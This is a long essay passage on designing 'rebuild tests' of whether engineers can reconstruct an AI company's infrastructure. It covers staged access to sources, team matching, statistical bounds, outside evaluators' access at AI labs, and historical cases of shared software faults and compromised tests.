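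Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. He suspected that the tools were immature, or that papers left out how their authors had organised the machines. This is worrying for anyone who wants to rebuild an AI stack, because the save-and-restore code for a large training run also has to work on a cluster.

The newest papers behind these results date from 2017, and tools for running large clusters have improved a great deal since. One person made all the attempts, and some of the methods were so well known that lecture notes explained them. He classed a method as highly difficult if it took more than 1,500 lines of code, far fewer than an AI stack contains. The success rates are weak evidence of how today's engineers would do, but the selection problem would distort a modern comparison in the same way.

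### Releasing the sources in stages

Raff's longest successful reproduction took four and a half years, on and off. He suggests that researchers record how long a reproduction takes under particular conditions, rather than only whether it succeeds. Examiners can do the same in a rebuild test by releasing the sources in stages. A team starts with public sources and gets the internal documents only when it stalls or reaches a deadline. If it stalls again, it may talk to an author. Public sources come first because a team that has read the internal documents can no longer test what it could do without them.

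The examiners have to define a stall beforehand, for example as five working days without progress on the standard. They should keep that definition from the team, which may otherwise wait for help instead of working on a hard problem.

Suppose three equally able teams of outside engineers are rebuilding the save-and-restore code, which has to survive twenty kinds of failure. (The teams and all the numbers are invented.) By day 10 each team's code can handle 12 of them, and by day 15 none has got any further. The examiners then treat the teams differently:

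| Team | Access after day 15 | Code handles 18 failures | Code handles all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Still public sources only | Day 45 | Day 60 |
| B | Internal documents | Day 21 | Day 30 |
| C | Internal documents, and an author from day 24 | Day 21 | Day 25 |

Team B finished 30 days before team A, so the documents saved an estimated 30 days. Team C finished five days before team B, so the conversation with an author saved another five.

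If the examiners had tested only team C, they could easily have underestimated how much the documents helped, because the team dealt with the easy failures first. It dealt with 12 failures in its first 15 days, and six more in the six days after it got the documents. At its earlier pace, those six would have taken seven and a half days, which suggests that the documents saved only a day and a half. But team A needed 30 days for the same six failures.

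The error can also go the other way, because teams learn as they work. By day 15 a team has built a test cluster, broken it many times and found out how its storage behaves. It might well have sped up in the third week without any documents, and the examiners would then credit the documents with what the engineers taught themselves. Comparison with Team A corrects for this, because Team A had the same 15 days of practice and got no new source.

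Even with parallel teams, the estimates hold only for the order in which the examiners released the sources. The author saved five days for a team that had already read the documents. She might have saved 25 days for a team without them, because she could have explained much of what they contain. The company therefore can't add up separate estimates to find out how much time all the sources save together.

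The example also doesn't show how long a new employee would take if she had the documents from her first morning. She could finish sooner because she would avoid two weeks of dead ends, or take longer than expected if the other engineers needed those two weeks to understand what they read. To find out, the examiners would need a team that starts with the documents.

### Testing a specification on its own

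Clean-room software development separates a written description from everything else a team might know. One group studies an existing program and writes a specification of what it does. A second group, which has never seen the program, writes new code from the specification. Companies use this method to avoid infringing copyright, which protects a program's text but not its function.

In *NEC v. Intel*, which a US federal court decided in 1989, Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. For the trial, NEC had an engineer write equivalent microcode without access to Intel's. His version also resembled Intel's in places, and the judge treated this as strong evidence that the hardware and the task had caused such similarities.

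A rebuild test can show whether a specification is sufficient if one group writes it and a second group writes code from it. If the original authors write the specification, the test also shows how much of their knowledge they can put into words. If recent hires write it after studying the code, the test shows how much a newcomer can learn from the code alone. In both cases, the second group should know nothing about the component beyond what is in the specification. When their code fails, the examiners then have only one document to check for a missing requirement.

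Both groups can still miss a dependency that nobody noticed. If the original works only because an old library happens to write files in order, the specification will probably omit that. The second group may also build the component without understanding it. If the specification includes a forty-second wait before retrying a failed write, they can implement it without knowing about the storage collapse. Their code would pass, but they wouldn't know what to change when the company bought new storage. A good specification for this purpose therefore gives reasons, which a legal clean room doesn't require.

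Like notes that someone writes specially for a test, a specification is weak evidence about the company's everyday records.

### Written questions and accidental hints

When a team is allowed to consult the authors, the record of its questions is one of the most useful results of the test. Each entry should give the question, the answer, the time, and what the team did next. If three teams all ask what happens when the storage system fails, the documents need a page on that.

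Questions should preferably go through the examiners in writing, as they did in the Nth Country Experiment. Writing is slower and loses some of what people learn by working side by side, so it is a poor way to test whether an author can train a successor. To test that, the examiners can let the author and successor talk freely and record the conversation. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to keep the recordings or minutes of their meetings in a tamper-proof system, so that anyone who disputes a grade can check them. A rebuild team and its examiners may need such a record just as much.

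The examiners must also decide whether authors may volunteer information. If the team asks whether the code retries failed writes, an author could truthfully answer "yes". An author who answers "yes, but not straight away" also reveals the delay, which is the part the team would have struggled with. Either rule is reasonable, but the test is easier if authors may volunteer hints.

Authors are not the only source of leaks:

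- A failure report can contain the answer. If the examiners tell the team that its code "overloaded the storage by retrying too soon", the engineers no longer have to discover the problem. Telling them only that a save failed is closer to what they would see in a real run.
- So can anything the company leaves on a borrowed cluster.
- Employees who aren't part of the test may try to help.

After the test, the examiners can compare the rebuilt code with the original to look for leaks. As in the Intel case, a resemblance proves little if the task has few good solutions. Any competent team might add a delay before retrying, but if the delay is exactly forty seconds in both versions and no experiment explains it, the examiners should ask where the number came from.

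### What AI companies let outsiders see

A company may be unwilling to give outside engineers its internal documents, let alone its code. Recent promises to outside evaluators, who assess the risks of AI companies' models, give some idea of how much access a company might allow. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither promise included testing what the staff understand.

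Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access they may receive includes source code, training data, technical documentation and discussions with engineers. This covers most of what a rebuild team could want. But OpenAI offers only "some of" the resources its own researchers use, and chooses them according to what each evaluation needs.

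The terms for three of the teams differ a good deal:

| Team | What it gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | OpenAI chooses which employees they can talk to freely |
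| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI approves the team's members and decides on requests for more access |

The details of METR's access come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the length of Apollo's stay comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

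So far, Anthropic has come much closer to the promise than OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Soon after announcing the programme, OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

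Some restrictions that weaken an evaluation would suit a rebuild test. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that employees "help you find your blind spots". She is right about evaluations, which exist to find problems, but in a rebuild test an employee who points out a blind spot gives the team the answer. Examiners therefore need to control, or at least record, such contact.

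Other restrictions would damage the test. METR can't see Anthropic's model architecture, which is how the model's parts fit together. Outsiders would struggle to rebuild Anthropic's training code from internal documents without that information, and the examiners couldn't fault the documents for what the company had removed. Save-and-restore code depends much less on such secrets. Writing it requires knowing how many numbers to save and where they are, but hardly anything about what they do. A cautious company could therefore start with components like this, and list every passage it removed so that the examiners can check whether a removal caused a failure.

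Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having laboratory employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Outside engineers could be a greater risk than evaluators, because they have to learn in detail how a component works to rebuild it. A ban on working for competitors would also put off some of the best candidates, who write this kind of software for a living. An employee who watches the team all day may also give hints without meaning to.

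Thieves may also target outsiders. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A company can reduce the risk by having the outside team work on the company's premises and machines, as OpenAI does with Transluce.

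Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from a result. Apollo's team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. Under the same rule, examiners might be unable to report that a team passed only because an author told it about the delay. METR faced a similar problem in its report on Anthropic and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's cuts but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat. Before the test, examiners and the company should agree that the report will at least state each team's access level and whether the team needed an author's help.

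Most companies can avoid much of this cost, because outside engineers who use only public sources need no internal access, and recent hires already have permission to read the documents. A company needs to give an outsider access to its records only if it wants to know whether a complete stranger could use them.

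## Choosing comparable teams and deciding how many to test

A brilliant outside engineer may rebuild the save-and-restore code faster than an average original author, even though only the author remembers the storage collapse. An examiner who compared only their times would wrongly conclude that the author's knowledge did not help. Conversely, if a weak team of recent hires fails despite having excellent documents, the company may blame the documents and spend months rewriting them unnecessarily.

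Examiners can measure the effect of an access level by randomly assigning engineers to it, which balances skill on average. They can't randomly assign who wrote the original stack, so original authors, recent hires and outside engineers may differ in skill as well as in their history with the stack. Examiners therefore have to make the teams as alike as they can in other respects.

### How much skill varies

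In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) gave eight outside companies the same three-day machine-learning job. Each had to write a method for making a model forget selected data in stages and add it to an existing codebase. Three companies scored above 90%, two scored between 50 and 70%, and three scored below 50%. An AI developer picking an outside team at random from these eight would have been as likely to get one that scored above 90% as one that scored below 50%.

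These companies had already been through some selection. The researchers approached 97 companies, 20 applied, and 12 of those withdrew or were turned down. The spread among all companies that sell this kind of work could well be wider.

General ability also matters in work that seems to depend on practical know-how. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices do laboratory work for eight weeks. Among those who could learn only from the internet, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

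### A calibration task

One remedy is to first give every team a calibration task on an unrelated system that none of them has worked on. The task should need the same general skills as the rebuild but none of the same facts. A program that passes messages between machines would be a poor choice, because engineers who build one learn what happens when thousands of machines retry at once. A program that divides computing time among users would be safer.

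Suppose two teams get these results (the numbers are invented):

| Team | Calibration task | Save-and-restore code | Rebuild time divided by calibration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 10 days | 8 days | 0.8 |
| Outside engineers | 5 days | 8 days | 1.6 |

Both teams rebuilt the code in eight days, but the outsiders were twice as fast at the unrelated job. At the authors' general speed, the outsiders would have needed about 16 days for the rebuild. On this estimate, the authors' knowledge of the component halved their rebuild time.

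The estimate is rough because it assumes that a team twice as fast at one job would be twice as fast at another, but some delays, such as waiting for a test cluster, are the same for everybody. A team can also have a bad week. Picking teams with similar calibration results beforehand is safer than correcting for a large gap afterwards. But if outsiders are generally stronger than the authors, the few who match the authors' scores will include some who had an off day during calibration and will do better in the real test.

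A calibration task also helps identify authors who understand their component but no longer write much code by hand. They will be slow at both the calibration task and the rebuild, while authors who have merely forgotten the component will be slow only at the rebuild.

METR uses a qualifying test for a simpler purpose, to keep out people who can't do the work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the people METR hires to time its tasks must have a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years' relevant experience, and must then pass a task in their field. Those who pass may still differ a great deal.

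### Matching on experience

Examiners can also match teams by background. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI models to predict the results of scientific experiments, compares them with human experts. It matched each expert's field to the questions, so that physicists answering biology questions wouldn't lower the human score. Similarly, an engineer with ten years of experience in web design isn't comparable to an original author with ten years in large storage systems.

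But matching can go too far. If the outsiders must have everything the authors have, including experience saving training runs on thousands of machines, only engineers from rival AI companies will qualify, and they may know things that aren't in public sources. A sensible rule is to match on general background, such as years of programming and experience with programs that run on many machines, but not on past work with similar components.

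CVs are also a noisy signal of competence, according to Schons and colleagues, who tried to estimate machine-learning talent from the CVs of consultancy staff. A calibration task is therefore worth the time even when the teams look well matched on paper.

Readers need to know who took the test, because "three senior engineers" could describe very different teams. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting on chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers the human participants whom evaluators compare with the models. Under this standard, evaluators should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. A report that calls them experts must also give their field. A rebuild report should include at least this much detail about its teams.

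### Volunteers

A company that asks for volunteers to work for two weeks without AI will get people who like working that way. They have probably kept in practice, so their results will overstate how well the rest of the staff would do.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this made the speed-up look smaller than it was, presumably because the developers who gained most from AI stayed away. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it believes changed who took part.

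A company testing its own staff can avoid relying on volunteers by drawing names at random from everyone eligible and treating the test as ordinary work. To keep anyone from rigging their draw, Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign participants using random numbers from a public source, at times the researchers had registered in advance. A company could do the same to show that it didn't redraw until it got its best engineers.

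Outside engineers can't be required to take part, but the examiners can still choose at random whom to invite, offer enough money to attract busy people and report how many declined. METR finds most of its participants through its staff's professional networks. This is practical, but an AI company that recruited outsiders this way might end up testing friends of the original authors.

### Team size, pay and time

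A larger team is more likely to include someone who already knows the answer. If each engineer has a 20% chance of having seen a storage system collapse under retries, a team of two has a 36% chance of including at least one who has, and a team of four has a 59% chance. Comparing two authors with four outsiders would therefore favour the outsiders for reasons unrelated to public sources.

Pay affects how long people persist. METR paid its participants bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues report that this encouraged some of them to guess, or to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR would pay for up to eight hours on a task, but these skilled participants succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half, a result Kwa and colleagues regard as artificially low.

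Outside engineers paid by results might likewise abandon a rebuild that salaried employees would finish. Paying everyone for the full period, with the same bonus for meeting the standard before the deadline, would remove most of the difference. Some would remain, because an original author whose colleagues will see the result has a reputation to protect.

METR ran RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, differently. It gave participants eight hours to get the best score they could, so nobody could gain by stopping early and METR could compare how far people got. However, participants could use AI tools, so their scores are a poor guide to what similar engineers could do in a rebuild test.

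Teams should get equal working hours, not just equal calendar time. Original authors often have to leave a test to fix something urgent, so two calendar weeks may give them only six days of work. Graders should also not know which team wrote the code. Hong and colleagues mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them, and examiners can do the same with code after removing names and comments that would identify the team.

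### Whether anyone can do it and whether most teams would

If one outside team rebuilds the save-and-restore code from public sources, that proves the rebuild is possible, even if every later team fails. METR used this logic to check that its tasks were possible, by having a person complete each one at least once. Many of those people were METR's own staff, so it excluded staff attempts when it calculated how long a typical professional takes. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment likewise could show only what a very able team can do.

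One success by a team of outside engineers may be enough, since the company could try to hire the same people again in an emergency. But the original authors' successors will be whoever works there at the time, so the company needs to test a sample of recent-hire teams to learn whether most would pass.

Let *p* be the share of all comparable teams that would pass. If the examiners draw *n* teams at random and keep them apart, all of them will pass with probability *p*ⁿ. For example, if only 20% of teams could do it, three out of three would pass less than 1% of the time, so three passes are good evidence against a figure that low. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that survives is the solution of *p*ⁿ = 0.05:

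lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

The same reasoning gives an upper bound when every team fails, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Teams tested | If all pass, at least this share would pass | If none pass, at most this share would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 14 | 81% | 19% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. Examiners who always used the lower bound would overstate the true share in no more than 5% of their tests.

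Five passes out of five is the smallest perfect result that supports the claim that most teams would pass, since four out of four puts the lower bound on the pass rate at only 47%. If one team fails, the examiners need seven passes out of eight. Two passes out of three are compatible with almost any pass rate, with bounds of 14% and 98%.

A company with good records may also fail to prove that they are good. If 80% of its possible teams would pass, five teams chosen at random would all pass only about a third of the time.

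Comparing two groups is harder still. Suppose three teams of hires with the documents all pass and three similar teams without them all fail. If the documents made no difference and three of the six teams were going to pass anyway, all three would be in the group with documents by chance one time in 20. So even the most extreme result possible with six teams only just meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

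These calculations treat every pass alike, but examiners usually also know how well each team did. A team that finishes in half the time and whose code survives every failure is better evidence than one that barely passes on the last day. But one team's comfortable pass is little evidence of how much other teams vary, so a company that can afford to test only one or two teams should claim only that the rebuild is possible.

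### The chance of finding a weakness

A company may care more about noticing a problem than about measuring its pass rate. If a share *f* of attempts would fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to work out how many comprehension audits a company needs, where *f* is the share of the company's pieces of work whose contributors would fail an audit.

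| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest number for one quarter. An audit meeting may last no more than ninety minutes, plus preparation, but few companies will run 17 rebuilds. With three rebuilds and a failure rate of 25%, the chance of finding at least one failure is only 58%. At lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors look for warning signs, such as code that people barely reviewed, instead of choosing at random. Companies could choose components for rebuild tests in the same way, but then they could no longer use the results to estimate the failure rate for the whole stack.

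The table assumes that auditors choose the work at random and that failures are independent, meaning a failure on one piece of work doesn't make a failure on another more likely. Independence is doubtful inside a company. Suppose each group understands either everything it approves or nothing, and a quarter of groups understand nothing. If one group approved all 17 pieces of work, the 17 audits have a 25% chance of finding a failure, the same as a single audit. Spreading the audits over four groups raises the chance to 68%. Bodkin and colleagues suggest spreading some of the audits across a company's units, which would help.

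### People who work apart can make the same mistakes

Teams that never meet may also fail on the same problems. Some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and accepting the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on software meant for safety-critical systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

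Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students couldn't discuss the work with one another, and they emailed their questions to the researchers so that nobody would accidentally reveal something in conversation. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all the programs on the same million cases.

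Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that revisits the data.

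Some of the shared faults came from mistakes that are easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities. The programmer with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

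Supporters of the majority-vote method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. One reasonable concern is that 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. Shape of Code notes that people made far fewer errors in later studies and suggests that this may be because the experiment used students. If so, professionals' programs would fail less often, but professionals could still make the same mistakes as each other.

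Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Forty-eight of their programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on the same two conditions, where many used the wrong kind of circle to enclose three points. The AI models may share these errors because they learned from similar text. But students and AI agents both had trouble with geometry, which suggests that some parts of a task are harder for everyone.

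Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how and where people develop software would probably not greatly reduce shared failures. Examiners can keep two rebuild teams from talking by putting one in London and the other in Toronto, but both may still assume that a failed write should be retried immediately.

The bounds for a single component still hold. If a requirement is hard for everyone, fewer teams will pass, and the examiners are estimating that lower pass rate. As long as they draw the teams at random and keep them apart, five passes out of five support the claim that most comparable teams could pass the same test.

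The claim does not extend to the rest of the stack, because every team may fail on the hard parts of another component. Agreement between teams also does not prove that their code is right. All 27 students passed the 200 tests, including those whose programs shared faults. If the examiners' cluster is too small for immediate retries to overload the storage, five teams could all leave out the delay between retries and still pass. The examiners might find this fault by testing on a larger cluster, but not by adding a sixth team.

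### Insiders as a finite group

Outside engineers are a sample from a very large population, but a company may have only a dozen engineers who maintain its save-and-restore code. If it wants to know about those twelve, it can test all of them and doesn't need a formula to estimate how untested engineers would do.

Suppose that two of the twelve know the component well enough to rebuild it and the other ten don't. The company draws four at random. The chance that the first is one of the ten is 10/12, the chance that the second is too is then 9/11, and so on:

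10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9 = 42%

A random team of four therefore has a 42% chance of including neither expert and a 58% chance of including at least one, in which case it would presumably pass. If managers choose the team, they will almost certainly include an expert. A pass would then usefully show that someone in the group has the knowledge, but not how few people have it.

To find out whether a rebuild depends on particular engineers, the company can declare some engineers absent. It draws their names at random on the morning of the test, so that they can't brief their colleagues first, and nobody may contact them until the test ends. If the remaining engineers fail, the company learns what would happen if the absent ones resigned, without actually losing them.

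A few absences are quite likely not to reveal the problem. If four of the twelve are away, both experts will be absent only 9% of the time. If only one engineer knows the component, she has a one in three chance of being among the four.

If the company can spare everyone, a better design is to divide all twelve people at random into three teams of four that work at the same time. Two experts can be on at most two teams, so at least one team must manage without them. If all three teams pass, either at least three people know enough or a team without an expert worked it out. Running the teams one after another would disrupt daily operations less, but the later teams might hear how the earlier ones did it.

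Real departures are rarely random. A rival is more likely to hire the best engineers, and friends may leave together to start a company. Another test without the people whom colleagues name as the experts would therefore be useful. It is harsher than removing people at random, but it can reveal only a dependence that people already suspect. Random absences can also reveal that everyone relies on a quiet engineer whom nobody thought to name.

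### Getting more from the same budget

Repeating a whole project is expensive, but Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, followed four companies that built the same system from the same specification, after a call for tenders to 81 companies. If an AI developer tested four teams and all of them passed, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the pass rate would be only 47%.

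The company can test more teams if each rebuilds something smaller. It could ask eight teams to write only the part that keeps the previous checkpoint safe during a crash, instead of asking two to write all of the save-and-restore code. Very small jobs are a mistake, since newcomers lose an hour or more getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

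Testing only a small part also leaves out its connections to other parts. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusions to small pieces of large systems because many faults occur where components meet. Eight teams might all protect the previous checkpoint correctly, yet none might notice that the machines' shares of a checkpoint come from different steps. A reasonable compromise is to have many teams rebuild one part and a single team rebuild the whole.

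Examiners who record completion times, as Raff recommends, should include teams that never finish in the results. METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge makes long tasks look shorter than they are. In one of METR's task collections, only 61% of attempts succeeded.

Kaplan–Meier analysis, a method from medical research, makes use of unfinished attempts. At each finish, the examiners multiply the share of teams still unfinished by the proportion of the teams then at work that did not finish. Suppose five teams start a rebuild with a 60-day limit (the numbers are again invented):

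| Day | Event | Teams at work just before | Estimated share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A team finishes | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 25 | The company recalls a team for an emergency | 4 | 80% |
| 30 | A team finishes | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 40 | A team finishes | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 60 | Time runs out for the last team | 1 | 27% |

The three successful teams took 30 days on average, but it would take an estimated 40 days for half of all teams to finish. This estimate includes the 25 days the recalled team worked, and the examiners don't have to guess what that team would have done later.

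This is fair only if the team left for reasons unrelated to its progress. If it left because it was stuck, the method will make the rebuild look easier than it is. Hong and colleagues were stricter in their main analysis, counting the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished. For a rebuild test, it makes sense to calculate the result both ways and report whether it changes.

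### When hardly anyone succeeds

Even a large test can reveal little if almost every attempt fails. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work related to making viruses. They had 153 participants, far more than any rebuild test is likely to have. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the AI models of mid-2025, and 76 could use only the internet. To succeed, a participant had to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus within eight weeks.

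Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. This is too imprecise to conclude that AI made no difference or did harm. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

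The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that 150 people would have been enough to detect. The work turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and a pilot had led the researchers to underestimate the difficulty overall but overestimate the difficulty of growing cells. A rebuild test needs a pilot too, and one team may be enough to show that a component is so hard that every team will probably fail, or so easy that documents can't make a difference.

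Hong and colleagues learned more from measuring how far people got. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. Those 21 results depend on each other, because nobody can reach a late step without completing the earlier ones, but they suggest a modest benefit that the count of complete successes couldn't have revealed.

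Examiners of the save-and-restore code can likewise count how many of the twenty kinds of failure each team's code survives. Suppose code from the three teams with the documents survives 17, 18 and 18 kinds, and code from the three teams without them survives 9, 11 and 12. All six teams fail if passing requires all twenty, yet the documents clearly seem to have helped. The examiners should decide on this measure before the test, or they will be tempted to choose whichever measure makes the difference look largest.

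## Keeping teams from preparing narrowly

Suppose a company announces in January that a team of recent hires will rebuild its save-and-restore code in June. Their manager clears a month of their time, has one of the original authors drill them on storage failures, and finally gets somebody to write down why the code waits forty seconds. They pass easily in June. The company now has a few more engineers who can rebuild that code. But the pass is almost no evidence about whether they could rebuild the company's other components, whose records nobody has improved.

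Narrow preparation is practice that raises a team's test result without raising its general ability to rebuild. Managers can describe almost any practice as useful training, so examiners need a way to tell the two apart. The simplest is to see whether the gain carries over to a component the team did not expect.

That check needs a comparable team that didn't prepare, because one component may be harder than the other. In this invented example, both teams rebuild the save-and-restore code and then, as a surprise, the program that feeds training data to the machines. Each program has to survive twenty kinds of failure.

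| Component | Failures survived, prepared team | Failures survived, unprepared team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save-and-restore code (announced) | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Data-feeding program (surprise) | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The preparation was mostly narrow. The prepared team's software survived seven more failures than the other team's on one component, but only one more on the second component. If the prepared team's data-feeding program had survived 16 failures, that would have suggested that the engineers had learned something general, such as how to test software that runs on thousands of machines. With only one team on each side, though, a difference of one or two failures could easily be luck.

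### Whether practice does any harm

There is a decent argument that examiners shouldn't worry about narrow preparation or treat it as cheating. People learn to rebuild software by rebuilding it. Authors forget their code, and working on it again seems to help them remember, so a rehearsal may be what they need. Bodkin and colleagues count such preparation as a secondary benefit of comprehension audits, since they expect people who may face an audit to try harder to understand their work.

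But practice mainly teaches what people practised. Office workers use the same exits in a fire drill as in a real fire, whereas an AI company can't know which component it will have to rebuild. It can test only a few, and those few represent the rest of the stack only if nobody has given them special treatment. The hires spent a month on save-and-restore code and learned nothing about the data pipeline in that time.

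Which side is right depends on what the company wants to learn from the test. Rehearsal is harmless if the company cares only about its save-and-restore code and the engineers keep rehearsing, but it will mislead a company that wants to judge the whole stack from one component.

Educators have argued about narrow test preparation for decades. Supporters of using test scores to hold schools accountable say that teaching to the test is fine if teachers concentrate on the broad skills it covers. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) checked whether teachers were doing that in a large, poor urban district that published its schools' scores. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and a different one from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. They reported scores as grade levels,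 where an average third-grader scores about 3.7 in spring and 0.1 is roughly a month of school.

| Year | Test | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year of use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year of use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

On the old test, which teachers no longer had a reason to prepare for, the median school scored about four months below its 1986 result. After the researchers adjusted for newer national averages, its score on the old test was about six months below its 1990 score on the new one. Anyone who saw only the district's own figures would have thought that maths had dipped and recovered.

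The children might not have tried hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave some of them a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind. Their scores were within a month of their scores on the official test, so low motivation is an unlikely explanation. This result also suggests that the children hadn't just memorised particular questions. But their skills carried over much less well to another test, which the researchers wrote to cover the same content with different types of question. Maths scores on that test were seven months lower, even after an adjustment for difficulty based on pupils in two other districts.

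The results for reading were weaker. In 1990 the median school did about as well on the old reading test as on the new one. All of these findings are preliminary and cover one grade in one district. A critical article, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, points out that the researchers identified neither the district nor the tests. The complaint is fair, because the omission makes the work very hard to check. But the researchers could not have gotten access without secrecy. Another district withdrew a few weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

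The result on the parallel form is the most useful one for a rebuild test. A test in which examiners change only the file names and the number of machines is a parallel form, so a narrowly prepared team will do well on it.

### Guards who had seen the attacks

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium, tests its guards with mock attacks. In 2003, each mock attack cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them for real. In a suspicious result that June, the guards won all four scenarios, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two.

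The site manager asked for an investigation. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards had watched simulations of all four scenarios the day before. They denied that this affected what they did or what they told the others. The investigators judged the results tainted and unreliable. The guards may have won even without the preview, since the simulations could have been too pessimistic. But the leak meant the exercise could not provide realistic data on how they would perform, which was its purpose.

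The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that similar things had happened since the mid-1980s. They said managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, trained them on that building, replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones, and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. The investigators found these witnesses credible but had no documents to support or refute their accounts, so the older allegations are much less certain than the events of June 2003.

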